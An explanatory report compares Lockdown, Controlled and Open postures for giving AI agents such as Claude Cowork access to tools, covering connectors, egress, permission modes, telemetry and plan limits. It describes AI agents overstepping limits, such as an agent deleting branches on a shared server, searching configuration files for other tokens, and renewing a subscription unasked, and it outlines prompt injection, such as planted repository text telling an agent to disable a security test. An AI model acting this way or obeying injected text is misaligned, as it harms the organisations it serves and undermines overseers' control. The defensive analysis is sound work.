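# Lockdown, Controlled and Open: three risk postures for giving AI agents access to tools

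## AI agents, their tools and the ways access can be limited

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, run code or pay a supplier, and it can do several of these in a row before anyone checks. An organisation that deploys an agent must therefore decide which systems it may reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, and how closely staff will monitor it.

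People use the word "agent" loosely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent therefore has a model that selects actions, tools that perform them, and a loop that runs the model again to get the next action until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit. The software that runs the loop is called the harness.

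### One tool call

A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), sets the order in which messages pass between the model, the harness and the MCP server, the program that offers the tool.

In the running example used by Pirch and colleagues, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness first requests a list of tools from each connected server. Each entry contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The harness gives these entries to the model together with the user's request. The model then returns a structured proposal, such as calling the weather tool with New York as the location, but this changes nothing outside the model until the harness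 acts on it. The harness checks the proposal against the organisation's rules and may allow it, refuse it or ask a person. If the proposal passes, the harness sends it to the server, which runs the function and returns the forecast. The harness adds the forecast to the running list of messages and calls the model again, and the model proposes the next step, writing to the spreadsheet. The harness returns error messages to the model in the same way, so that it can correct a bad date, for example, and retry.

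Because the model only produces text, a rule applied between the proposal of a tool call and its execution can hold regardless of what the model outputs. Such a rule is optional, however. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of that step to whoever builds the application. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, says that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. What the agent can access depends on the machine it runs on, the controls on that machine and the credentials within its reach.

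### What an agent can reach

A connector links an agent to one service, such as a mail system, and may give the agent several tools at once: search, draft, send and delete. The service accepts only requests that carry credentials (a password, a key or a token), which determine whose authority the agent acts under. OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials that cover a single task, and to avoid long-lived or shared ones.

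Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes a stricter arrangement in Claude Cowork, the office agent made by Anthropic, where he is deputy chief of information security. When Cowork runs remotely, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated, temporary environment that the connector tokens never enter. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the real token to each request, so an attacker who gains control of the agent finds no token to steal.

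Egress is network traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs. An egress allowlist limits this traffic to listed destinations. Telemetry is the machine-readable record of the agent's work. Cowork's telemetry includes every tool call, with its parameters, its duration, whether it succeeded and which user's session it belonged to. An administrator can stream this telemetry to the system where security staff already investigate incidents.

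Tools also differ in their effects. Some only read data, while others make changes, which range from saving a draft that anyone can delete to sending money that may be impossible to recover. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server's developer label each tool by whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether repeating a call does any harm, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a label is missing, the default is the riskiest value. The labels are only hints, since a dishonest server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, and the project tells developers to rely on network controls or sandboxing for real guarantees.

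Tools that only read data can still be dangerous, depending on what else the agent has access to. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can hold back the reply, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may disclose them through another permitted route. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless in a session with no way to send anything out, but much less so alongside a tool that can post to the web.

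### Overreach and prompt injection

OpenAI's guide compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and vendor record, and escalates if something looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and chooses which of its tools to use.

Now the agent discovers that a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the payment limit, every component in the chain would let the payment through. But nobody told the agent to renew anything, and a renewal commits the company to a contract. The employee would have recognised this as a new commitment and asked first, while the conventional program would have stopped.

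An AI agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for without any attacker being involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "overeager" behaviour and gives cases from an internal log of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a code base), it began deleting branches on the shared server. Another agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. Such actions are hard to catch because each looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic distinguishes them from honest mistakes, in which the agent has a fact wrong, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The distinction matters less for someone setting access rules, because the engineers' remedy in both cases is to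 block the action.

Unlike accidental damage, prompt injection needs an attacker, who hides instructions in content that the agent will read. The agent then follows them instead of its user's. The invoice agent is exposed because outsiders write the invoices. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text planted in the code repository directs it to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Such attacks are possible because the loop described above puts tool results in the same list of messages as the user's request, and, as Pirch and colleagues explain, current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions within that list. In August 2026, Willison named both accidental damage and injection as problems and said that injection worried him more.

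Injection and the subscription call for partly different defences. To steal data by injection, an attacker needs an agent that can see private information, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three stops the attack. Clinton ranks the egress allowlist as the strongest control against injection because it keeps the agent from sending stolen data to the attacker. The allowlist does not prevent the subscription, because the money goes to a vendor the company already deals with.

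### Removing, approving and watching

An organisation can limit harm in three ways. It can remove a capability, so that the agent cannot take the action. It can require approval from a person, a fixed rule or an automatic classifier before the action runs. Or it can let the action run and watch, relying on records and a quick response.

Removing a tool gives the firmest guarantee that an agent won't use it. To prevent an agent from deleting the production database, for example, Clinton suggests taking the delete action off its tool list, since the agent cannot call a tool it does not have. This guarantee is much weaker for some products because, as he notes, an agent with a browser or a command line can often reach the same result another way.

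Limiting an agent's access can reduce the work it completes, and the limits themselves need upkeep. In a small test in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), an agent that needed only to read and write files also had a general command line, and it acted beyond its task in four of ten runs. When Goel reduced the tool list, such actions disappeared, and the agent completed six of ten tasks instead of seven. A difference of one run is far too small to establish that the limits reduced completion, but the direction is what one would expect. Anthropic's engineers note that somebody has to configure each new capability in a sandbox.

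Clinton writes that refusing requests for agents produces "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents that the organisation has not approved and cannot see. OpenAI gives a similar warning about controls that make legitimate work difficult. Clinton's company and OpenAI both sell agents and want customers to approve them, so the claim deserves some caution, though refusals are known to have the same effect with other office software.

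Requiring approval preserves the agent's capability but takes people's time and attention. The agent has to wait while someone decides, and reviewers get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in front of them. The study is Anthropic's own, and the company was arguing for replacing people with a classifier. The information shown to reviewers also matters. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because reviewers learn almost nothing from the name of a familiar service.

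Monitoring an agent interrupts nobody, and it may well be enough for actions that people can reverse. Its weakness is that the response can come too late. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Responders also need to be able to both stop the agent and revoke its tokens, two steps that staff easily confuse. Stopping the agent may leave a token it has already passed to another service valid, and revoking the token does not halt work in progress. Somebody also has to read the records, which may contain prompts full of personal or confidential material. The records can also be unreliable. Pirch and colleagues found that most of the open-source agents they looked at keep their logs in plain files that a malicious add-on can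 overwrite.

The three limits do not suit the subscription case equally well. Removal would stop the agent from paying the invoices it is supposed to pay. With watching, the company would learn of the renewal only after it was already bound by it. OpenAI proposes the third limit, approval, under which routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person. Someone still has to write a rule that distinguishes the two. A check on vendor and amount would let the renewal through, while a check for a matching purchase order would probably stop it.

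### Least privilege and least agency

These limits follow an old principle of computer security called least privilege, which gives a program or user only the permissions its task requires. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents, saying that an add-on that fetches the weather should not have access to private email, and one that summarises documents should not send network requests without authorisation.

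Least agency extends least privilege from what an agent may access to how much it may do on its own. The term became common with a list of ten risks published by OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security guidelines. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the list on 9 December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as granting "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Clinton's version, granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, is hard to distinguish from least privilege.

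Anthropic runs an agent that helps with technical emergencies. It could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 the company switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to the newer Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any engineer had arrived, the agent found the cause in the logs and asked a second agent, which had access to the code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since made the practice routine.

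A review of permissions before and after the upgrade would have found no change. The agent had the same right to post messages, but it was now using that right to set another agent to work. Least agency adds the questions such a review leaves out: how many steps the agent may take before someone decides again, whether it may hand work to other agents, and what is the most serious thing it can finish in the meantime. It is harder to apply than least privilege because permissions can be listed, while autonomy has no agreed unit, and because much of an agent's value lies in steps its users did not spell out. Clinton's lesson is to limit access and actions rather than rely on beliefs about what today's model can do.

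*Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, describes three risk postures, each a different mix of removing access, requiring approval and monitoring. Under Lockdown, the organisation switches the agent off and blocks unsanctioned use. Under Controlled, it turns the agent on for approved groups, with approved tools, limits on write access and regular review. Under Open, users choose most tools themselves, and the organisation relies mainly on detecting and responding to problems.

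## What Lockdown, Controlled and Open each permit, monitor and require

The names Lockdown, Controlled and Open come from two vendors' guides to Claude Cowork. Harmonic Security, which offers to help companies secure Cowork, published its guide on 10 March 2026 and last revised it on 14 September. MintMCP's *How to Secure Claude Cowork for Enterprise Data Access* (2026), dated 20 March, describes the same three postures in a short paragraph each and credits nobody for them. It is unclear who used the names first, because Harmonic Security has rewritten much of its guide since March and the current text does not give a date for the three postures. One company probably borrowed from the other, since both suggest, for example, that a Controlled organisation limit the agent's browser to between five and ten approved domains.

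Harmonic Security says it saw the three postures in conversations with security teams that were deploying Cowork, but it doesn't say how many teams there were or how they fared afterwards. MintMCP gives no basis for the postures, and it sells a gateway that it recommends to organisations choosing Controlled. The scheme fairly describes what some practitioners do and advise, but neither company offers outcome data, so their guides can't show whether a Controlled organisation suffers less harm than an Open one.

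### The settings side by side

The table below follows the September revision of Harmonic Security's guide and uses a few new terms. A plugin is a package that may bundle connectors, written instructions and scripts. A scheduled task runs at set times, usually with nobody watching. A blocklist, unlike an allowlist, permits everything except what it names. The permission mode sets whether a person (Manual), a classifier (Automatic) or nobody (Skip) checks an action before it runs. The Compliance API and OpenTelemetry are two ways for an organisation to get records of the agent's work.

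| Setting | Lockdown | Controlled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Regulated industries; organisations without admin controls | Most enterprises | Innovation teams, power users, low-sensitivity work |
| Connectors | Off | Admin-approved, write tools blocked one by one | Users enable them |
| MCP servers | No user-added servers | Organisation's allowlist only | Allowlist, plus user additions after review |
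| Browser | Off | Off, or a strict allowlist | On, with a blocklist |
| Plugins | Blocked | Private marketplace, fixed versions | Marketplace, plus users' own installs |
| Egress | Off | Off, or package sites and tested destinations | Broader allowlist |
| Scheduled tasks | None, as the agent is off | Read-only, on a reviewed list | Users' discretion, within policy |
| Permission mode | None, as the agent is off | Manual or Automatic | Automatic; Skip discouraged |
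| Monitoring | Blocks on personal accounts | Compliance API and OpenTelemetry, weekly review | Compliance API and OpenTelemetry, real-time alerts |
| Training | Notice that Cowork is not approved | Mandatory before access | Recommended |

Tables like this go out of date quickly, but in early October 2026 this one matched Anthropic's help page for administrators on the main switches. Cowork is on by default in most organisations, one switch turns it off for everybody, and a separate switch controls whether sessions may run in the cloud on Anthropic's machines instead of on employees' computers.

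Harmonic Security lists computer use, in which the agent operates the screen, mouse and keyboard directly, as unavailable on company plans. But Anthropic is now gradually extending it to those plans through a newer interface that merges chat with Cowork, though it still doesn't work in tasks started from the Cowork option. Harmonic Security also wrote that a company's endpoint security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine where local sessions run code. Anthropic now lets administrators run their own sensor there, in a beta for macOS and Windows.

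Two security firms give conflicting accounts of whether administrators can turn off Dispatch, which lets an employee start tasks on an office computer from a phone. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), last updated on 12 June, tells administrators to turn off a switch labelled "Enable Dispatch". Harmonic Security, writing three months later, found no documented switch on any plan, so administrators have to check the console. Harmonic Security also withdraws several of its earlier claims, including one about a setting for keeping prompts out of telemetry. It now says that setting appears never to have existed, so a company that relied on it would not have had the protection it expected.

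### Lockdown

An administrator can switch off Cowork in a minute. The browser extension, the desktop app's built-in browser and cloud sessions take a few minutes more because each has its own switch. Most of the work in Lockdown is dealing with what employees can still do after these are off.

An employee with a personal Claude account can sign in on the same machine and use everything the company has turned off. A tenant restriction prevents this. The company's network proxy adds a header with the company's account number to every request bound for Anthropic, and Anthropic then refuses sign-ins to any other account. The traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must first decrypt it, which many companies already do and others would have to set up. Harmonic Security says that without this restriction, the administrator's switches are "a suggestion, not a control". Only some subscription plans include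 the restriction, and the guide advises organisations on other plans to consider blocking the site outright.

Even a working tenant restriction has gaps. Anthropic's documentation lists the website, the desktop app and programmatic access as covered. It does not list the mobile apps or the Chrome extension, so Harmonic Security tells readers not to assume they are covered. In any case, traffic from a phone on a mobile network does not go through the company's proxy. Harmonic Security's guide therefore also advises security staff to watch for Claude traffic from accounts the company does not manage.

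Logging is useful even while nobody is allowed to use Cowork, because the Compliance API's feed of account activity starts on the day an administrator first enables it and can't recover anything earlier. A company that enables it on the first day of a pilot has no baseline, and one that enables it a month in has lost the month it would most want to examine. Harmonic Security also suggests creating the access roles now, with no permissions in them, so that turning Cowork on later doesn't accidentally give everyone access.

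Lastly, someone has to answer requests for access. The guide includes a notice telling staff that Cowork is not approved and how to ask for it. If, as Clinton argued, refusal pushes employees towards agents their employer can't see, an organisation that spends a year in Lockdown without answering requests has probably not kept agents out.

### Controlled

Controlled is the posture that Harmonic Security thinks most enterprises should aim for. Administrators choose in advance nearly everything the agent can touch.

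An administrator can set each tool in a connector to run automatically, require approval each time, or not run at all, and employees cannot override the setting. A company can therefore let the agent read Slack channels while blocking the tool that posts to them. The guide advises blocking write tools, such as those that send email or post messages, unless someone makes a case for allowing one.

MCP servers need a different mechanism. Administrators push a file to each computer listing the servers that may run there, and each entry can identify a server by name, start command or web address. Matching by name gives no protection, since the user picks the name and can give a rogue server an approved one. Harmonic Security repeats Anthropic's warning about this and tells administrators to match on the command or the address. It also points out that in the desktop app this list doesn't affect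 connectors that come with a Claude account. Only the tool-by-tool settings control those, so a mail connector could still be free to send messages after an administrator has locked every server on the list.

Plugins come from a private marketplace, and administrators pin each approved version with a cryptographic fingerprint of the marketplace file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the app rejects the file. This protects against a supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's account, replacing a reviewed plugin with a harmful one.

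Egress limits are less complete than they look in the table. They apply to code running in the agent's sandbox but, as Anthropic confirms, not to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or MCP servers, including the Chrome extension. The fetching tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, and owners can turn web search off separately. But Harmonic Security's list of postures has no row for web search, so a company that copied the Controlled column exactly could close egress and still have an agent reading pages that strangers wrote.

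Whether to allow cloud sessions is the hardest choice in this posture, and Harmonic Security leaves it undecided. A cloud session's sandbox cannot reach the company's internal network, and the session keeps working when a laptop closes. But the files that administrators push to company computers don't apply to a cloud session, because it doesn't run on one. The limit on which folders an employee may connect is among those that disappear. A company that built its Controlled posture on device management would lose a good part of it by turning on one setting, although the limits set in Anthropic's console, including the blocked connector tools, would remain.

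Since August 2026 Anthropic has also offered inference hooks, in beta. Before the model runs, Anthropic sends the conversation so far to a server run by the customer and waits five seconds by default for a verdict of allow or deny. The server can't delete a password from a prompt and let the rest through. Harmonic Security recommends recording the verdicts for a while before enforcing them, since every prompt in the company has to wait for the server.

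Before they get access, staff must complete training on prompt injection, which folders to share and how to report incidents. Security staff review the logs weekly.

### Open

Under Open, employees enable connectors, install plugins and schedule tasks as they see fit, within a written policy. A new MCP server still goes through a light review, an allowlist still limits egress, and automatic plugin scanning stays on.

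The biggest change is that the browser may now visit any site that isn't on a blocklist. Harmonic Security recommends blocking banks, health portals, cloud consoles and internal administration tools, among other sites, because Anthropic blocks few categories itself. Omissions from a blocklist are harder to spot than omissions from an allowlist, because people complain when they can't reach a useful site, but nobody notices that a payroll site was left unblocked until the agent goes there. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it. PromptArmor reports that in its tests the Chrome blocklist did not appear to restrict access at all. Its page dates from June and Anthropic may have fixed the fault since, but an organisation that relies on a blocklist should at least try to open a blocked site.

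Monitoring is nearly the same under Open and Controlled. The table lists weekly review for one and real-time alerts for the other, but Harmonic Security's detailed checklists include both measures for both postures. The difference is in what the agent could already have done by the time an alert arrives, such as reading data under Controlled or sending an email under Open.

This makes the training requirement hard to defend. Training is mandatory under Controlled but only recommended under Open, even though the checklist for Open relies on users knowing how to stop a suspicious task immediately and whom to tell. If anything, training should be mandatory under Open and only recommended under Controlled.

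Running two postures in one company is also harder than the table suggests. Harmonic Security recommends Open for innovation teams, which implies that other teams have something stricter. Admins can use roles to give or deny a group access to Cowork and to set its connector tools. But the browser's site lists and the egress rules apply to the whole organisation, and Anthropic says its plugin settings for groups are "not a security boundary". If finance also has the browser extension, loosening the site lists for an innovation team loosens them for finance too. A separate organisation within the same enterprise account might solve this. In its *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, Anthropic asks customers to choose that structure early because it is hard to change later.

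### Manual, Automatic and Skip

In Manual mode, the agent pauses before each action so the user can allow or deny it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In Automatic mode, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't fit. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* explains that after a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In Skip mode, neither a person nor a classifier checks the agent's actions, except that the agent must get permission before permanently deleting a file, as it must in every mode.

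Administrators have limited control over which mode members use. Anthropic gives them one setting for whether members may use Automatic mode and another for whether new tasks start in it. On Enterprise plans, new tasks start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel, where they start in Automatic. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that this panel now runs as a Cowork session once an Enterprise administrator has enabled cloud sessions. Members can change mode during a session, so a company that wants Manual mode for everyone has to remove the Automatic option rather than rely on the default.

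Connectors have their own approval rule. An organisation can let members choose "Always allow" for a connector tool, but Anthropic leaves this option off by default, so members must approve each write tool again for every task. Tools that only read need no approval if the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their read-only tools, so the agent asks for approval for every tool, including harmless searches.

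Turning on "Always allow" removes those interruptions, but it also removes a check that users may think they still have. Anthropic notes that in Automatic mode, the classifier does not screen a connector tool set to "Always allow" unless the connector labels the tool as destructive. Sending an email doesn't destroy anything, so a mail tool set to "Always allow" would probably run without a check from either a person or the classifier.

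Prompts also need a rule for when the user doesn't answer. If a prompt from a task started through Dispatch goes unanswered for ten minutes, the app denies the action and continues the task. This is safe but may leave the work half done. But Harmonic Security reports that, until 13 August 2026, an unanswered prompt in a cloud session could count as approved if the session's environment had disconnected in the meantime.

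### What the Compliance API and OpenTelemetry record

Security staff or their software can request a session's transcript through the Compliance API. It includes the user's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the text those tools returned. Cowork also sends live telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard, with an event for each prompt, each decision on a tool call and each result. Alerts depend on the telemetry, while investigations rely mostly on the transcripts. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes a shared account identifier that lets staff match records from the two.

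According to Harmonic Security, transcripts omit images, PDFs, costs and the list of MCP servers the user had configured. They also cut each tool result at 10,000 bytes unless the person requesting them raises the limit. If a customer record takes up 100 bytes, an investigator would see only the first 100 records in each result. For sessions on an employee's computer, transcripts also omit anything the agent does there that never passes through Anthropic's servers.

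OpenTelemetry includes costs, and its tool-call parameters can reveal commands and file paths. A setting controls whether it also includes the text of prompts. Two Anthropic pages describe the default differently, so Harmonic Security advises choosing a value explicitly. Data can also go missing without an error. If the company's collector accepts only gRPC, a common transmission format, Cowork switches to another format and the collector receives nothing. Older versions of the desktop app send no events for cloud sessions. An empty dashboard could therefore mean either no activity or a broken connection. Anthropic tells administrators to confirm that the dashboards are receiving data before the first pilot user starts.

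MintMCP wrote in March that the Compliance API left Cowork out entirely, and offered its gateway as the remedy. The claim about the API is out of date because Anthropic made Cowork transcripts generally available on 26 August. The older audit log still contains no Cowork events, and Anthropic cautions that OpenTelemetry does not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

### A weekly sales report under each posture

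Suppose a sales analyst wants an AI agent to compile a report from the company's customer records and email it to her manager every Monday at 7 a.m. The agent needs a tool to read the records, a tool to send email, and permission to run unattended. The records include notes that customers typed into a web form, so strangers can write text that the agent will read. If the email tool can send to any address, all three parts of Willison's trifecta are present.

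Under Lockdown the agent doesn't run, and the analyst builds the report by hand or with the customer database's reporting features. The company loses perhaps an hour of her time a week. The remaining danger is that she exports the records and uploads them to a personal account. The tenant restriction should stop her on her office computer but may not on her phone.

Under Controlled, the agent can do most of the job. Harmonic Security permits scheduled tasks that summarise or report, but not ones that send messages. Cowork has no administrator's switch for scheduled tasks, so this rule depends partly on policy, but blocking the mail tool enforces the important part, the ban on sending. The agent reads the records and leaves the report in the analyst's workspace, and she sends it when she arrives. MintMCP suggests two intermediate arrangements: the agent could write a draft for her to send,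 or the mail tool could accept only internal addresses. Restricting addresses would let the report go out at seven and still prevent a hidden instruction from making the agent mail the records to an outsider. It would not catch a wrong figure or stop the agent from sending the report to the whole sales team.

Even this version may stall. If the customer-records connector is a custom one without read-only labels, the agent needs approval just to read, and nobody is there to give it at seven on a Monday. Anthropic's *Configuration reference* describes a solution only for customers who run the model through their own cloud provider or gateway. Their users can approve a tool for all later runs of a scheduled task, and an administrator can make that approval expire. With a 30-day limit, a user would have to renew the approval for a weekly report at every fifth run.

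Under Open, the analyst connects the database and her mail account herself and sets the schedule, and the manager gets the report before breakfast without anyone reviewing it first. If a customer's note contained an instruction to copy in an outside address and the agent followed it, the monitoring system might raise an alert, provided someone had written a rule for such recipients, but the data would already have left by the time anyone responded. Harmonic Security reports that Anthropic advises against using scheduled tasks for sensitive data or consequential actions. Customer records are arguably sensitive and sending an automatic email is arguably consequential, so the task is a poor fit for Open even though the posture permits it.

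For this task, the practical difference is that Controlled requires one click on a Monday morning, so that a person looks at the report before it goes anywhere, and Open does not. The check seems well worth the effort. For an agent that answers three hundred customer emails a day, approving each one would take up most of the time the agent saves, and an organisation might reasonably decide differently. This is a reason to choose a posture by workload wherever the product allows it.

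### Who makes the decisions

Every posture requires people to decide things about the agent. What changes is who decides, how often, and whether before or after the action.

In Lockdown, administrators carry nearly all of the burden, maintaining the proxy and handling requests for access. Users approve nothing, though they do the work themselves. Under Controlled, administrators have far more to do, especially at the start. Anthropic tells customers to assemble a rollout team that includes the account's owner, the people who run identity and device management, one owner for every connected data source and two or three enthusiasts from each department. After launch, administrators review plugins, domains and logs. Harmonic Security adds a monthly check of roles, because some role settings include each new Anthropic feature without notice.

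That effort spares users many decisions. If fifty employees each run four tasks a week that could use a mail tool, and the tool asks for approval once per task, together they make two hundred decisions a week. An administrator who blocks the tool makes one, and perhaps a few more when people ask for exceptions. These figures are invented, but the ratio is realistic, so blocking tools one by one is less work than it sounds. It is also cruder, because the administrator decides without seeing any particular email, while a user who approves a message can see who will receive it.

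In automatic mode, a classifier makes decisions that users would otherwise make. This requires no attention from users, but it uses more of the plan's usage allowance.

Under Open, administrators skip much of the preparation, but users have to do more, judging whether a plugin is trustworthy and whether a site is safe. Incident responders do the remaining work of sorting real alerts from false ones, stopping tasks and tracing where data went, under time pressure because the action has already happened. Neither Harmonic Security nor MintMCP estimates the hours this work takes, so an organisation comparing the staff time each posture requires has to work from the task lists.

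### Similar bundles under other names

Anthropic publishes three example configurations of its own, called Standard, Restricted and Locked down, for customers who run the model through their own provider. It describes them as illustrative, not as presets to select. Under Standard, users can add their own connectors, extensions need a valid signature, and the company receives telemetry. Restricted confines the agent to one folder and the company's own domains, and bans extensions and locally added MCP servers. Locked down also removes web search, page fetching, scheduled tasks and all egress from the sandbox. The agent can still work on files in its folder, so the sales analyst could ask for a report from an exported file but could not schedule one.

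Anthropic recommends Standard for most enterprise deployments. Harmonic Security recommends Controlled for most enterprises and would allow less than Anthropic does, since letting users add their own connectors is closer to what it calls Open. Anthropic earns more when people use the agent more, and Harmonic Security earns more when people worry about it more, so neither recommendation deserves much weight on its own. Locked down also has a drawback, because it turns off automatic updates and leaves the customer's staff to distribute every security fix.

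PromptArmor numbers its tiers from most permissive to strictest. Tier 1 keeps nearly everything on, with telemetry. Like Controlled, Tier 2 allows only plugins and connectors that the organisation has chosen. It also forbids standing approvals, but it lets the browser visit any site outside a blocklist, which Harmonic Security allows only in Open. Tier 3, also called Locked Down, turns off plugins, connectors and network access from the sandbox, but the agent can still work with local files. PromptArmor says Tier 3 has no access to external data, although its comparison of the tiers shows web search on in all three.

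OpenAI used the word lockdown before either March guide, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 13 February. OpenAI began extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June. The mode is meant for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. An administrator can assign it to particular people through a role, so it is easier to combine with other postures than Cowork's organisation-wide settings.

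Lockdown Mode is a ChatGPT setting meant to close the routes by which stolen data could leave. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables Deep research and Agent mode. Users can still upload files and share conversations. Hidden instructions, in an uploaded file for example, may still reach the model and spoil an answer. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

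In company workspaces the mode does not disable connected apps automatically either. Administrators choose which apps and actions to keep, using a risk scale from OpenAI. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against write actions in a trusted app when an attacker might see the result. Reading from a trusted app, or writing where only trusted people can see the effect, counts as medium risk. The analyst's Monday email would be medium risk if the mail tool could reach only her manager, and high risk if it could reach any address. Both versions would fall in the same category under Harmonic Security's division into read and write tools.

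## Risk frameworks for choosing a posture

An organisation can usually rule out one or two postures before it weighs any risks. A law or contract may forbid an agent from handling certain data, or a subscription plan may lack the settings a posture requires. To choose among the remaining postures, the organisation needs to work out what a particular agent could do wrong, and security teams have published several frameworks for this.

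### Health data and other contractual limits

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any supplier it lets process patient records. Harmonic Security wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's agreement excluded Cowork, and suggested Lockdown for teams waiting for coverage. That advice is out of date for some of them, because Anthropic now lists Cowork in the desktop app as covered once the customer has applied a special configuration.

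Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* describes two steps for bringing Cowork under the agreement. First, the account's primary owner accepts the agreement and enables HIPAA for the organisation, which is possible only on an Enterprise plan. This doesn't yet cover Cowork, so the owner must then apply the configuration to Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic currently offers the configuration only to customers who have an account team at the company. The owner can't remove it afterwards, so a hospital should check beforehand which features its staff would lose.

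The configuration turns off cloud sessions, Dispatch, the built-in browser, computer use, the tool that fetches web pages and Skip mode. Connectors, MCP servers and the Chrome extension can stay on, but the agreement doesn't cover them, so patient data has to stay out of them. A clinic could have Cowork summarise patient files in a folder on an office computer, and schedule the job there, but it couldn't let the agent read the same records through a connector. Staff may not notice the difference, and they can add local MCP servers themselves unless an administrator has blocked this, so the configuration alone won't keep patient data inside the covered features.

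An agent therefore can't handle patient data under the Open posture, but it may be able to under Controlled if it works on local files. Being covered by the agreement is a legal status and doesn't show that a mode is safe. The agreement also covers Automatic mode and even a Claude Code mode that bypasses permission checks, and Anthropic leaves customers to decide whether to allow them.

Many companies can buy only from suppliers that have passed an independent security audit, such as SOC 2 or an ISO certification. Harmonic Security found no Anthropic page stating whether Anthropic's audits cover Cowork, and tells customers to ask Anthropic for a written answer. Anthropic also gives administrators no central way to delete the history of sessions on employees' computers, which is a problem for companies that must delete personal data on request.

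### What a subscription plan can enforce

Controlled requires a company to limit Cowork to approved groups, but a company on Anthropic's Team plan can only turn it on or off for everyone. Anthropic reserves custom roles, which give each group its own features and connectors, for Enterprise plans. It introduced these roles on 9 April 2026 and added limits on individual connector tools on 28 May, according to its *Release notes*. Harmonic Security still recommends Controlled to "mature Team organizations", though it acknowledges that their switch is all-or-nothing. The closest they can get is to buy seats only for a pilot group, but then nobody else can use the ordinary chatbot either.

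Companies on the Team plan can't block personal accounts either. Tenant Restrictions, the feature that does this, is available only to Enterprise plans and organisations on Anthropic's developer platform (*Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*). A Team company that turns Cowork on for its staff can't block Claude's website instead, so traffic from personal accounts gets through too. It would have enforced settings for company accounts but only a written policy for personal ones.

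Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* describes another control for enterprise customers, a setting that stops outside Claude accounts from linking supported connectors with a company email address. An employee could still upload a file to a personal account but couldn't connect that account to the company mailbox. The check relies on the identity that the connected service shares, not on the network, so it should also work on a phone, where the tenant restriction may not.

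Most of these limits disappear on the Enterprise plan, which any organisation has been able to buy online without speaking to a salesperson since February 2026. A company that stays on Team can realistically choose between Lockdown and a version of Controlled that applies to everyone. Open is a poor fit for Team because it relies on detecting and investigating problems, and only Enterprise customers can retrieve session transcripts.

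### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic's security reviewers ask about each proposed use of an agent. The first is what untrusted content the agent will read, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or a public code repository. The second is what actions it can take, and under whose identity. The third is its blast radius, or how much damage it could do if it goes wrong. Clinton estimates this as scope times severity, with scope running from one file to the whole organisation and severity from an anomaly to a true incident. The fourth is whether staff can tell the agent's actions from the user's, and whether the records reach the company's security monitoring system.

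Clinton attaches no numbers to scope or severity in the formula, so two careful reviewers could rate the same agent differently. The questions are more useful for finding out what to change. Clinton says the goal is to find the conditions under which the reviewers would approve the agent. For example, if the blast radius is too large, they can remove a tool and ask the questions again.

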